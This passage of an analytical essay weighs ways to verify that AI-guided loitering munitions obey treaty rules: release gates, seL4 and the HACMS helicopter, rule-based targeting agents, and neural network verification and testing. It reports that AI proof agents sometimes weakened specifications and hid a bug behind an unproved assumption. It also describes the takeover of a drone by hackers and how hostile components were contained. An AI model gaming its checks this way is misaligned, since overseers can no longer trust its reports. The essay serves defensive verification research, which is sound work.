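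A gate can be proved to apply a rule correctly and still fail to achieve the rule's purpose. Suppose the network requests an attack at 20:59:50 and the dive takes 21 seconds. The gate releases the weapon because it is not yet 21:00, and the warhead explodes eleven seconds too late. The designers can fix this by having the gate arm the detonator only while all the conditions hold, and recheck them many times a second until impact.

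R2 has a similar problem. Suppose six munitions share a limit of two attacks, and one attack has already happened. The third and fifth munitions both read a count of 1, which is below 2, and both release. That makes three attacks, even though the theorem is true of every gate. It is safer for the operator's console to issue only two approvals, each valid once and for one named munition, so that no munition needs information about what the others are doing.

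The gate also can't identify the vehicle the operator approved. An approval could include coordinates, and the gate could require the munition to be within 30 metres of them when the warhead goes off. If the launcher drove away, the operator would have to approve the attack again. But the network could still pick the wrong one of two vehicles parked side by side, and the theorem still wouldn't cover R3, the type of target. The gate doesn't steer the munition either, so a munition with a disarmed warhead could still hit someone at high speed, and it is heavy.

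The theorem also depends on things outside the code:

| What the proof assumes | How the rule could fail anyway |
|---|---|
| The position reading is right | An enemy sends false satellite signals |
| The clock is right | Someone sets it an hour slow before launch |
| Only a human can use the approval key | A program on the console approves every request |
| The gate controls the only line to the detonator | A forgotten test connector also sets it off |
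| The processor works, and nothing else writes to the gate's memory | A camera chip with direct access to memory overwrites the limit on attacks |
| The munition runs the proved code | The host loads another version after the inspection |

Arms inspectors could use a gate's list of assumptions to see what they still have to check by other means. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* is a public example of such a list for a much larger program, the operating system kernel seL4. Among its assumptions are that about 340 lines of assembly code, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, and devices with direct access to memory all work correctly. Reviewers can concentrate on those places instead of rereading the whole program.

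The assumption about the key matters most for R4. A valid code proves that the sender had the key, but the sender could be a program. Mittelsteadt's method requires inspectors to trace the command to a human source, so the open zone has to extend to the operator's console, or at least to the path between the button and the key. The physical keys that Gubrud and Altmann want operators to carry would help, though an operator could leave one plugged in.

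### seL4 and the helicopter

If the gate and the network run on the same processor, the gate depends on the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls which memory each program can access. The best-known proof of a kernel is the one for seL4. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* reports that when this proof was first completed in 2009, it covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C and was about 200,000 lines long. Testing and student projects had found 16 bugs before the main verification began, and the verification found another 144.

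The core theorem is that the kernel's C code does only what its specification allows. Later proofs showed that, with suitable settings, a program can't change data without permission. On some processors, the proof extends to the compiled file that the machine runs. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, adds that the verification still covers only one processor core at a time, and that a faulty processor would invalidate it.

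Heiser puts the effort for the first proof of seL4 at 11 person-years, excluding the reusable tools. Design, programming and research brought the total to about 25 person-years. Heiser also says that effort grows with the square of the specification's size. By that rule, a gate with a specification one-twentieth the size of seL4's would need one four-hundredth of the proof effort, or about ten days of one person's work. That is probably too low. RockSalt, a checker of about 100 lines that confines untrusted browser code, took up to two person-years according to Fisher and colleagues, and its proof was 10,000 lines long. A gate might well take between ten days and two years of one person's work.

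DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, tested seL4 on aircraft in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which Fisher, Launchbury and Richards managed. Its vehicles included a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with two pilots or none. At the start of the programme, professional hackers had six weeks with the vehicles and their source code. They took over the quadcopter in flight by telling it to ignore its operator and crashing the operator's computer. They could also have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an account of the work on seL4 and the helicopter.

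The researchers then rebuilt the software over three 18-month phases. In the second phase, they ran seL4 on the mission computer and divided it into two partitions. One held the critical code, including communication with the ground, and the other held unverified camera software on Linux, an ordinary operating system. This time the hackers received full administrator control of the Linux partition, as if they had already broken into it. They destroyed the camera software during a test flight of the quadcopter, but after six weeks they had not escaped the partition or disturbed the flight.

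In the third phase the helicopter got a geofence, a monitor that overrides the other software to keep the aircraft inside a set area. The researchers proved the geofence correct and relied on seL4 to protect it from tampering. At the final demonstration, neither malware from a disloyal maintenance worker nor malware preinstalled in a camera module could make the helicopter leave its area. In February 2017 the helicopter flew a mission in Arizona under attack from rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick. The safety pilot on board never touched the controls.

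This is good evidence that a small amount of proved code can contain a hostile component. The Linux partition corresponds to the neural network in the munition, and skilled attackers with administrator rights are a harsher test than a network that misjudges a lorry. The geofence is also close to the half of R1 that concerns place. But nobody tested a gate on weapon release, and six weeks of failed attacks don't prove that the containment can't be broken.

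The bigger difference is that under a treaty, the cheater may be the weapon's owner, who can open the munition, change the wiring or replace the gate. HACMS assumed that the hardware was correct and concentrated on remote attacks. Even its disloyal maintenance worker was acting against the helicopter's owner, who wanted the fence to work. HACMS therefore supports the claim that the AI can't get past the gate, but it offers little evidence that a government couldn't.

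### What a proof costs now

Person-years of expert work would be a serious obstacle if every state had to repeat that work for every type of munition and after every update. AI has greatly reduced the expert time needed. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a teaching operating system whose kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. The agents, Anthropic's Claude Code, wrote nearly 1.3 million lines of proof and related definitions. The project took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in subscriptions, plus rented computers. Even if the two researchers did nothing else in that time, they spent less than seven person-months on a kernel roughly the size of seL4.

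The xv6 proof covers several processor cores and the start-up code, which seL4's does not. But unlike seL4's, it doesn't rule out one program learning another's secrets. The agents also had help from Kaashoek and Zeldovich, specialists who typed about 160,000 words of instructions. When an agent made no progress for days, the two usually found that they hadn't fully understood the problem themselves.

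Repairing the proof also became easier. The proof is about the exact bytes of the compiled kernel, so any change to the source code can break parts of it. The agents updated it 26 times as the kernel changed. The median repair took 35 minutes and two prompts, and the slowest took about twelve hours. An army that updates its weapons every month could therefore keep a proof current, which would have been hard to imagine with the methods of 2009.

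An inspector also wouldn't need to trust whoever wrote the proof, whether a rival government or an AI, because a proof checker confirms each step mechanically. Building and checking everything for xv6 takes about 81 minutes on a 24-core machine. The inspector would still have to read the statement of the theorem, which for the main xv6 theorem means 4,627 lines of definitions plus a standard processor model of about 21,000 lines. A gate's theorem would need far fewer definitions of its own.

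Inspectors need to read the statement being proved, because a valid proof of the wrong statement is worthless. Early in the project, agents sometimes changed a function's specification to make the proof easier, and one added an unproved assumption that hid a bug. Late in the project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich discovered that their crash-recovery theorem was empty because it assumed that the disk was fresh after every restart. An agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document, which they had not read in full. A host that wanted to deceive inspectors could deliberately weaken a specification or add such an assumption.

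*Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) describes how an AI agent turned a proof on paper into 1,938 lines of machine-checked proof for $139, while human reviewers focused on whether the formal statements matched the paper. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes a system that proves up to 77.6 per cent of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) presents a model for seL4 proofs that an organisation can run on its own computers, which matters because defence ministries may not want to send weapon code to an outside AI company.

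Cost was probably never the main obstacle to verifying a gate of a few hundred lines. The savings matter more for the surrounding software, such as the kernel, the radio receiver and the operator's console, which designers previously had to assume worked correctly.

### Are weapons too interconnected?

Mittelsteadt concedes that existing weapons would not fit the scheme easily. Their subsystems are often so interconnected that engineers may be unable to divide them into zones, and nobody designed them to have checkpoints. Mittelsteadt answers that arms control often takes time. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and was still destroying its chemical weapons in 2021, when *AI Verification* appeared. States could introduce the zones gradually, as they developed new weapons.

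The helicopter's conversion suggests that some existing weapons could change sooner. Its mission computer originally ran one large program on Linux, and Boeing's engineers did most of the conversion themselves. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* gives a simplified account of the steps. The whole program was first put into a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on top of seL4. This added no security, but it allowed the program to be split into several virtual machines with narrow channels between them. The engineers then rewrote the critical parts as small separate components, left the camera software in its virtual machine, where it could do little harm, and assessed the security of the whole system. In an earlier test flight, the safety pilot had noticed no difference in how the helicopter handled.

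One success on a helicopter doesn't show that the method works for weapons in general. The Little Bird already had separate computers for flying and for the mission, while a cheap munition may run everything on one board. According to the account of the retrofit, the method also works only for properties that the division into components can enforce, and it is less useful when a property depends on many or large trusted parts.

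A release gate requires much less redesign than a full retrofit, though. Designers don't have to separate navigation from targeting, because the gate divides the system at only one point, just before the warhead. They could put it beside the safety circuit that many munitions already have there. A gate also works for the distributed systems that Sari describes, in which one device finds the target and another attacks it. However complex the network of sensors and computers is, an explosive attack ends at a detonator. The gate can arm that detonator and leave the timing of the explosion to a sensor in the nose.

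The objection still applies to weapons with no detonator to cut off. A drone that kills by ramming its target has no separate release to block, because it attacks by steering. A gate would have to take over the steering, as the helicopter's geofence did, and would then need a trusted way to fly the drone somewhere harmless.

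## The case for targeting decisions made by explicit rules

A release gate checks only the last step of an attack. It doesn't show why the munition chose the long vehicle with the raised arm over the one parked beside it, or what would have made it abort the attack. Some roboticists and computer scientists want designers to write those earlier choices as explicit rules too, so that a person can read them and a computer can check them.

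### Arkin's governor

The best-known attempt is the "ethical governor" of Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Arkin and two colleagues described a prototype in 2009, with funding from the US Army Research Office. Like a release gate, the governor sits between a robot's control software and its weapons, but its rules go beyond place, time and approval to encode parts of the laws of war.

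Each rule has a plain-language description, a legal origin, a logical formula and a label that marks it as forbidding an attack or requiring one. The formula of one prohibition is:

TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

If both statements are true, the governor blocks the attack. Rules from the laws of war sit in a long-term memory that nobody can change without two-key permission, while a commander's rules of engagement vary with the mission. The governor first looks for a prohibition that applies. If it finds none, it looks for a rule that requires the attack, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged". If there is no such rule, it holds fire. Otherwise, it searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that does the least harm to civilians.

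In one simulation, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside a zone where it had permission to attack. The governor treated the cemetery as a cultural landmark, blocked the attack and reported which rule prohibited it. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a point where releasing a 500-pound bomb would spare both buildings, although the people in the taxi might have died.

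An inspector could learn a lot from the prohibitions, but less from the step that weighs civilian harm. For that step, the governor uses a table that rates a target's military importance from 1 to 5 and lists how much collateral damage is acceptable at each level. An inspector could easily read the table but couldn't tell from it whether the values are right, and Arkin's team made them up for the demonstration. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020), a survey of such systems, concludes that no known governor could work out whether an attack is proportionate. R1 to R5 avoid this difficulty because none of them mentions proportionality.

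Arkin's team also assumed that the weapon could identify targets accurately, which is the part that neural networks now do.

### Checking every run of a small agent

Two successful simulations are little evidence of how a program will behave in other situations. If the program makes its decisions using symbols, though, a computer can sometimes check every situation. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues have developed this method for programs called BDI agents, after beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are the statements the program currently treats as true, desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is acting on. The programmer writes plans, each listing the beliefs the agent must have before it takes a certain action.

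A small agent for the munition over the valley might have two plans:

1. While searching: if launcher(v) and inside(v), ask the operator to approve vehicle v, then wait.
2. While waiting: if approved(v) and inside(v), attack v.

A model checker is a program that explores every possible run of another program. This agent has three beliefs about the vehicle, each true or false, which makes eight combinations. It is always in one of three stages (searching, waiting or finished), so there are at most 24 situations. At each step, the checker follows all eight combinations of beliefs and therefore needs no assumptions about how vehicles or cameras behave. However long the munition flies, it can't reach a situation the checker hasn't covered.

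Suppose the inspector wants to check this property:

□(attack(v) → B launcher(v))

The box means "always" and B means "the agent believes", so the agent should attack only what it believes to be a launcher. The check fails because, while the agent is waiting, two of the eight combinations lead to an attack, and launcher(v) is false in one of them. The checker also prints the run that leads to that attack. At 20:46 the network scores the vehicle at 0.91, and the agent asks for approval. As the munition flies closer, the camera gets a better view of the crane, and the score drops to 0.6. The agent still attacks when the approval arrives, because plan 2 does not recheck the label. Adding launcher(v) to plan 2 fixes the mistake.

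The release gate described earlier would have allowed this attack, because the place, time, count and approval were all valid. Testers could easily have missed the problem too, because it occurs only if the score drops in the short interval between the request and the approval.

The B in the property restricts it to what the agent believes, which is a large concession. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) replace the claim that nothing bad ever happens with the claim that the agent never believes that something bad is happening. They argue that nobody can prove the first claim about a machine in the real world, whereas the second concerns only the program. If the network scores a crane lorry at 0.95, the corrected agent will attack it and the proved property will still be true.

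Their checker, Agent Java PathFinder, runs the agent's code on a modified Java system that can back up and try another branch. Many other model checkers examine a simplified model that someone has written by hand. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) notes that Agent Java PathFinder instead examines the code the agent will run in operation. An inspector therefore doesn't have to check whether a handwritten model matches the program.

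### What the checks cost

The 2013 study applied the method to an agent that flies a satellite to its place in a formation and switches to a spare fuel line if a thruster leaks. The agent's programmers had not written it with verification in mind. The main property checked was that if the planning software succeeds, the agent eventually believes either that it is holding its position or that it has a broken thruster. The checks ran on a 2.8 GHz laptop.

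| What the check covered | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One satellite reaches its position; no thruster can fail | 33 | 10 seconds |
| One satellite reaches its position; one thruster can fail, but repairs always work | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| One satellite holds its position or reports a broken thruster; any of three can fail | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| A leader never gives two of four satellites the same place | 1,563 | 10 min 53 s |

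The checks exposed mistakes that simulation and testing had missed. In one case, the agent had no plan for learning that a thruster was broken after it had aborted its manoeuvre. But when the researchers tried to extend the second property in the table to failures of all three thrusters, the check became too large to finish in a reasonable time.

The check on the leader resembles R2, the limit on the number of attacks. A group of six munitions could have a leader that assigns two attacks, and a model checker could show that it never assigns a third. But Dennis and colleagues explicitly left out malicious agents that send conflicting messages, which an enemy would certainly try to send.

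Each additional yes-or-no belief doubles the number of combinations. With ten vehicles in view and three beliefs about each, there are 2³⁰ combinations at every step, or about a billion. Computers have improved since 2013, but a few more vehicles would cancel out the improvement. Designers can avoid this problem by checking the plans for one vehicle at a time and separately checking the rule that chooses among vehicles. They have to design the agent for this from the start, so an inspector is unlikely to be able to do a useful check on an agent that wasn't built for it.

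A proof about the rules also doesn't rule out terrible results. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, studied a component similar to Arkin's governor, which predicts the outcome of each action open to a robot and keeps the least harmful ones. A checking program gave it four possible actions, each with any combination of four bad outcomes, for a total of 65,536 cases. The program proved that the component would choose an action that lets a human fall into a hole only if every other action would too.

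In a simulation on a grid of 25 squares, one of two people still fell into the hole 71.8 per cent of the time. The robot's first move was always towards its own goal, before it could tell that anyone was in danger. When the second person approached the hole, it lay between that person and the robot. The component looked only one action ahead, so it did not reject the first move. A munition could fail in the same way if it began a steep dive before the operator decided whether to approve the strike, and had nowhere harmless to go when the operator refused.

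Dennis, Fisher and colleagues verified a similar property in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* for an agent that controls an unmanned aircraft. The agent behaves unethically only when none of its available plans is more ethical. Weapons are an easier case if they can still hold fire, because they then have an alternative to an unethical attack.

### Three ways to combine networks and logic

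The small targeting agent is one kind of neurosymbolic system, in which neural networks supply beliefs and logical rules determine the decision. An inspector can read the list of predicates, the thresholds that turn scores into beliefs, and the plans. *NeuroStrata* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes building self-driving cars and delivery drones in roughly this way. Networks, guided by some symbolic rules, would process the sensor data, and symbolic programs above them would describe the scene and plan the mission. Theorem provers and model checkers could then verify these symbolic programs.

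*NeuroStrata* is mainly a research agenda. Its early results cover only training a video-interpretation network so that its output agrees with a written specification. Zheng and colleagues also want the symbolic programs to adapt to new data while the vehicle is operating. A munition that changed its targeting rules this way would probably break R5, and the rules in force would no longer be the ones an inspector had read.

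Another approach puts the logic into training. Engineers turn a rule into a number that measures how badly the network breaks it, and add that number to the error that training tries to reduce. For "attack only inside the area", the penalty could be

a(1 − i)

where a is the network's output for "attack" and i is 1 inside the area and 0 outside. An output of 0.8 outside the area costs 0.8, and the same output inside costs nothing. Training pushes the average penalty down, but a very low average can still hide a few serious violations. Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026), in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, rank designs by the assurance they offer. They put such softened constraints in the middle, above networks trained without requirements and below networks whose structure enforces the requirement.

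The middle of that scale is of little use to an inspector, because the finished munition still contains an end-to-end network. A "shield layer" is more useful because it stays in the finished system and assigns zero probability to any output that would violate a constraint. An inspector could read that layer and ignore the ones before it, much as with a release gate.

In the third design, a solver, which is a program that checks whether logical conditions hold, accepts or rejects a network's proposals. In AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics, the network suggests steps in a proof and the proof checker Lean verifies them. Chiatti and colleagues note that the proofs are verifiable even though AlphaProof can't explain why it tried a particular step. In a munition, the network might write a short plan, such as "search square C4, request approval, attack", and the solver would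 check the plan against the rules before the munition carried it out. The inspector would need to read the rules, the language in which the network writes plans, and the solver, but not the network.

In *RepV*, Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) had a language model write short programs for robots. An ordinary model checker took less than a tenth of a second to check each program against a formal rule. That is fast enough for most decisions a loitering munition makes, though the munition's onboard computer might be slower.

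RepV is a learned substitute for the model checker, meant for people who want to state rules in plain English. It was trained on 400 plans that the model checker had labelled. Its answers matched the model checker's at least 95 per cent of the time on driving tasks, and at least 90 per cent of the time for a walking robot and a drone that were not part of its training. It also attaches a probability to each answer.

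These are good figures for a tool that helps engineers find mistakes, but I would not want a treaty to rest on them, and neither would most defence ministries, because one answer in ten could be wrong. The probabilities also hold only if new plans resemble the ones the developers used to calibrate them, and a host that wanted to cheat would look for plans that don't. RepV was also slower than the exact checker, taking 2.5 seconds per answer. Once someone has written the rule formally, an inspector has little reason to use a learned judge.

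Chiatti and colleagues offer no measurements, and say their scales still need formal definitions and metrics. Even so, there is military interest: DARPA has had a programme on assured neurosymbolic learning, and one of Chiatti's co-authors works at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin.

### A question that no algorithm can answer

*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) argues that no computer can always make certain decisions correctly, however good its rules. In the paper's thought experiment, an engineer with a criminal past installs new control software for a railway switch. A robot guard must release the engineer if the software is harmless, and detain them if it would ever send a train onto a track where people are working. The guard has the complete source code and nothing happens by chance, so there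 is a right answer, but no algorithm can find it in every case.

The proof relies on the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given program will ever finish. Suppose a program H could always determine this correctly. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would finish when given its own text. If H outputs yes, D runs forever, and if H outputs no, D stops. When D is given its own text, it finishes if and only if it doesn't finish, which is a contradiction, so H can't exist.

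Englert and colleagues argue that a guard can't always spot dangerous control software, even when the software is known to finish within a fraction of a second. For any program B, one can write switch software that reads an input of n characters, simulates the first n steps of B, and throws the switch only if B finishes within those steps. This software always responds quickly, but it throws the switch on some input if and only if B eventually finishes. A guard who could always spot the danger could therefore also solve the halting problem.

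The guard's problem becomes an arms inspector's if we replace "throw the switch" with "fire outside the rectangle". No method can correctly determine, for every possible weapon program, whether it could break R1. This gives some mathematical support to Gubrud and Altmann's "virtually impossible" claim.

The theorem is about methods that must work for every program, but a treaty could limit which programs are acceptable. The small targeting agent has 24 situations, so a checker can visit them all. Its rule language has a fixed set of yes-or-no beliefs and no memory that can grow, so nobody could use it to write the switch software, which has to accept inputs of any length and simulate another program. The number of situations must be small as well as finite, because even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, too many for any computer to visit.

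Englert and colleagues concede that their cases may be rare and artificial. They also recommend that manufacturers supply a specification and a computer-checkable proof with the software. The host would then have to prove the software safe, and any weapon without a proof would fail the inspection. The inspector would never have to decide whether an arbitrary program is safe. Some weapons with safe software would fail too, but their owners could rewrite the software in a simpler form.

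### Rules that are clear only one at a time

R1 to R5 fit on a postcard. A weapon that followed detailed rules of engagement might need hundreds of rules, and then reading becomes less useful. Suppose that three of a munition's 200 rules are:

- Do not attack within 300 metres of a protected building.
- A hospital loses its protection while enemy forces are firing from it.
- Update the status of buildings every 30 minutes.

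Each of the three rules looks reasonable on its own, but together they allow an attack on a hospital 29 minutes after the last gunman has left. An inspector who read all 200 rules carefully could easily miss this, because 200 rules form more than 1.3 million groups of three.

*Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation* (Rehan, Ghahremani and Adriano, 2026) describes how a minor change to older rule-based software can force revisions across many connected rules, and how this burden helped push AI research towards statistical learning. In the paper's system, a language model drafts formal rules from goals that experts state in ordinary language. A solver then checks for contradictions and violations of safety requirements before any new rule is added to the existing ones. So far the system is a proof of concept with two driving scenarios.

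Inspectors could also use a solver to check whether the rules ever permit an attack near a hospital that nobody is firing from, and the solver would return the case with the 29-minute delay. But they would have to think of that question themselves, because a host that had planted the loophole would not suggest it. With R1 to R5, they know the questions in advance. Checking a large rule set against a few treaty rules therefore seems wiser than trying to understand the whole set.

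Another objection, from Nallur, is that designers have to decide beforehand what the rules will cover, so an autonomous machine may meet a situation for which it has none. This matters a great deal for a robot nurse, which might harm a patient by doing nothing. It matters less for compliance with R1 to R5, because a munition can hold fire whenever no rule permits an attack, which loses the army some opportunities but doesn't break the treaty.

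### What the inspector gains over a gate

For R1, R2, R4 and R5, explicit targeting rules add little to a release gate. They help more with R3, because an inspector would notice if the list of permitted targets included people, or if the threshold for "launcher" were 0.3 instead of 0.9. The rules can't show whether the network applies the "launcher" label to the right vehicles.

The other gain is that inspectors could verify what the munition does before it requests permission to fire. A gate can only block requests, while a model checker can also establish that something will eventually happen, for example that the agent always abandons its target after a recall message reaches it. It can also show that the agent never repeats a request the operator has refused. None of R1 to R5 requires either property, but the December 2025 draft included timely deactivation, and a future treaty might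 as well.

With explicit rules, however, the inspector has to trust more code. A program called an interpreter has to carry out the agent's plans, and the interpreter of Dennis and colleagues runs on Java. Other code turns coordinates and camera scores into beliefs, and the check in the satellite study did not cover this code. Arkin's prototype needed a logic interpreter, a program that generated statements about the scene, and a set of figures on weapon effects. For a very small agent, designers could replace the interpreter with a table that lists the action for each of the 24 situations, but this becomes impractical as the agent grows. The host also has to reveal more, since its targeting rules may be close to its secret rules of engagement.

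Even fully verified rules are no use if the network that steers the munition has its own connection to the detonator. Explicit rules therefore need a release gate, which works even without them. An inspector who could get only one of the two should ask for the gate.

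## The case for verifying neural networks directly

Inspectors cannot determine from a release gate or a set of explicit targeting rules whether the network labels the right vehicles "launcher". Both approaches also require an army to change its weapons. If inspectors could get enough evidence from the trained network itself, they could check R3 and the army could keep its existing design.

That evidence could come from mathematical proof, testing, or examining the network's internal activity. Most of the research comes from people who want to certify aircraft or monitor chatbots, so its usefulness to an arms inspector is partly a guess.

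### Bounding a network's output

A tester runs a network on one input at a time. A verifier is a program that takes a whole range of inputs, such as every moment between 21:00 and 21:10, and calculates limits that the output can't exceed for any of them.

A network with two units is enough to show how. Its only input is t, the number of minutes since 21:00, when the munition's authority to attack ends. Its output s is a score for "attack":

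h₁ = max(0, t)

h₂ = max(0, 2t − 8)

s = h₁ − h₂

Suppose the munition attacks if s reaches 5. The inspector wants a proof that the munition never attacks in the first ten minutes after the deadline, which means s stays below 5 for every t from 0 to 10.

The simplest method bounds each unit separately. Over those ten minutes, h₁ lies between 0 and 10 and h₂ lies between 0 and 12, so s lies between −12 and 10. These bounds don't show whether s can exceed 5. The upper bound is too high because it combines the largest value of h₁, which occurs at 21:10, with the smallest value of h₂, which occurs only up to 21:04.

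The verifier can do better by splitting the problem at t = 4, where h₂ starts to rise from zero. Up to that point, s equals t, so s is at most 4. After it, s = t − (2t − 8) = 8 − t, which is also at most 4. This proves that the munition does not attack at any instant in those ten minutes. If the threshold had been 3.5, the verifier would have returned a counterexample, such as 21:04, when the score is exactly 4.

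Splitting can require a lot of computation, because every unit that can switch between zero and a positive value doubles the number of cases. With 300 such units there could be 2³⁰⁰. Modern tools therefore first try replacing each bend with a straight line. In the example, h₂ is never less than t − 4, either before or after 21:04. Substituting that line gives s ≤ t − (t − 4) = 4, which proves the property in one step. The tools search for the lines that give the tightest bounds, and split only where those bounds are too loose to prove the property.

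### From 300 units to 138 million weights

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied an early method of this kind to a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Until then, dedicated tools had handled only networks with 10 or 20 units in a single hidden layer. The prototype used 45 networks of 300 units each. Together they took up less than 3 megabytes and replaced a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Each network received five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and both speeds, and scored five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient because the inputs vary continuously and a fault could lie between the tested points.

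Two of the ten properties required that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was directly ahead. The program proved both for all 42 networks checked, taking about eight hours for one property and three and a half for the other. A property about distant, slower aircraft took more than four and a half days of computing for 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on the other four. Another property was false for 35 networks, but the researchers later decided that this was acceptable because the networks were meant to favour repeating their previous advice. Similarly, an arms inspector who found a counterexample could easily end up arguing with a host who says the property was wrong.

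Verification tools now solve those problems routinely. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 combinations of collision-avoidance network and property within the limit of 116 seconds each. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, often needed about two seconds. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the competition's main track, including some much larger ones.

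| Network | Property | Proved | Refuted | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance, 13,000 parameters | Limits on the advice over a range of positions and speeds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Quadcopter controller and simulated flight, 275 parameters | The controller keeps the aircraft stable | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Image classifier, 138 million parameters | The label survives small changes to the picture | 18 | 0 | 0 |
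| Simplified object detector | The network still finds the same object after small changes | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic-sign recogniser, up to 1.8 million parameters | The label survives small changes to the picture | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, with many hard cases chosen on purpose | The label survives small changes to the picture | 27 | 11 | 22 |

The results depend at least as much on the type of network and property as on the network's size. The tool proved every property tested for the classifier with 138 million parameters. It proved none for the traffic-sign recogniser but found 36 counterexamples, which are also useful.

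Other tools cover more kinds of network. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes one that handles networks for video, three-dimensional scans and graphs such as power grids. It can't yet handle attention, the central mechanism in large language models. The competition included two image networks with attention, and although their designers had kept them shallow and narrow, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of 200 properties. A targeting network small enough to run on a cheap munition is therefore a more realistic candidate for proof than a language model that helps a headquarters choose targets.

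Verifiers have become easier to build. Vibecheck, which came second in the competition, was written over two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code. A treaty body could probably afford several independent verifiers. It would need more than one because verifiers make mistakes. One unfinished entry gave 955 wrong or unsupported answers, another tool gave 94, and even the winner gave one. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check, as is already done for ordinary software.

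Rounding is another source of error. Many verifiers model exact arithmetic, but the chip in a munition rounds every result, so a score very close to the threshold could fall on the other side of it. Armies may also round the weights to fit a network onto a small chip. NNV3 can allow for rounded weights by proving a property for every set of weights within a given distance of the original. In a test on handwritten digits, with the weights in one layer allowed to vary by up to 0.2 per cent of their range, it guaranteed the right label for 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for an earlier method. But it doesn't yet model the chip's rounding during the calculation.

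### What the proofs would cover

R1, R2 and R4 have the same form as the collision-avoidance properties. For R4, the property would be that the score for "attack" stays below the score for "keep searching" whenever the approval input is 0. An inspector can state this precisely in a line or two.

The camera makes R4 hard to prove. The collision-avoidance networks had five inputs, while the munition's network takes 327,680 brightness values, and R4 has to hold for every picture the camera could take. Proofs about image networks usually cover only small changes to one picture. In NNV3's tests on an object detector, for example, each value could change by one step out of 255. A thousand such proofs would leave almost all possible pictures uncovered.

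A designer could make R4 easy to prove. Suppose the munition attacks only if its score is positive, and the part of the network that processes the image can never contribute more than 50 points. The designer subtracts 100 points whenever approval is missing. Without approval, the score can't exceed −50 for any image, and even the simplest bounding method can prove this. But this design builds a release gate into the network, so the army still has to change its design, and a separate gate would give the inspector the same guarantee with less to check.

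For R3, the type of target, the closest property that can be proved is that a label survives small changes to the picture. That would reassure an inspector that a little noise won't change the label from bus to launcher, but it doesn't show that the original label was right. If the network mistakes the crane lorry for a launcher, a verifier may prove that it makes the same mistake for every slightly brighter or darker version of the picture. Zheng and colleagues argue that verified properties of a model give practical assurance only when someone has connected them to the requirements of the whole system. For R3, that would mean including the camera and the scene in the proof, which raises the problem of writing down what a launcher looks like.

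R5 is mostly a matter of protecting memory, and a proof about the network adds little to it.

Chiatti and colleagues also warn that guarantees about networks often rest on simplified assumptions or heavy computation. Special training can reduce the computation but may also reduce accuracy. Ladner and colleagues list six classifiers that engineers had trained to make proofs of such guarantees possible. One of them sorted small photographs into ten categories and was right 83.5 per cent of the time, with proofs for 66 per cent of the pictures. When the proofs had to cover changes to the pictures four times as large, a network of the same type was right only 57 per cent of the time, with proofs for 35 per cent. An army is unlikely to accept a targeting network with an error rate that high just because it is easier to inspect.

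### How many clean trials are enough?

Testing needs no access to the weights. Inspectors only have to feed the network its inputs and record what it decides.

Suppose the munition breaks R4, by attacking without approval, in a fraction p of encounters. If the encounters are independent, the chance of seeing no violation in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is large, a long clean run would be a remarkable coincidence. To get a 95 per cent upper bound, inspectors find the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

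(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

To bound the failure rate at 1 in 10,000, inspectors need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 47,000 in total to reach the same bound. At that rate, an army that sent 10,000 munitions into one encounter each would expect at most about one unapproved attack. That easily meets Nitze's standard, which concerns militarily significant violations.

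Instead of flying 30,000 munitions, inspectors would connect the munition's computer to a simulator and feed it recorded or artificial scenes. The scenes would have to differ from one another. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 30,000 in less than 17 minutes, but they would all show much the same scene, so together they would count as closer to one trial than to 30,000.

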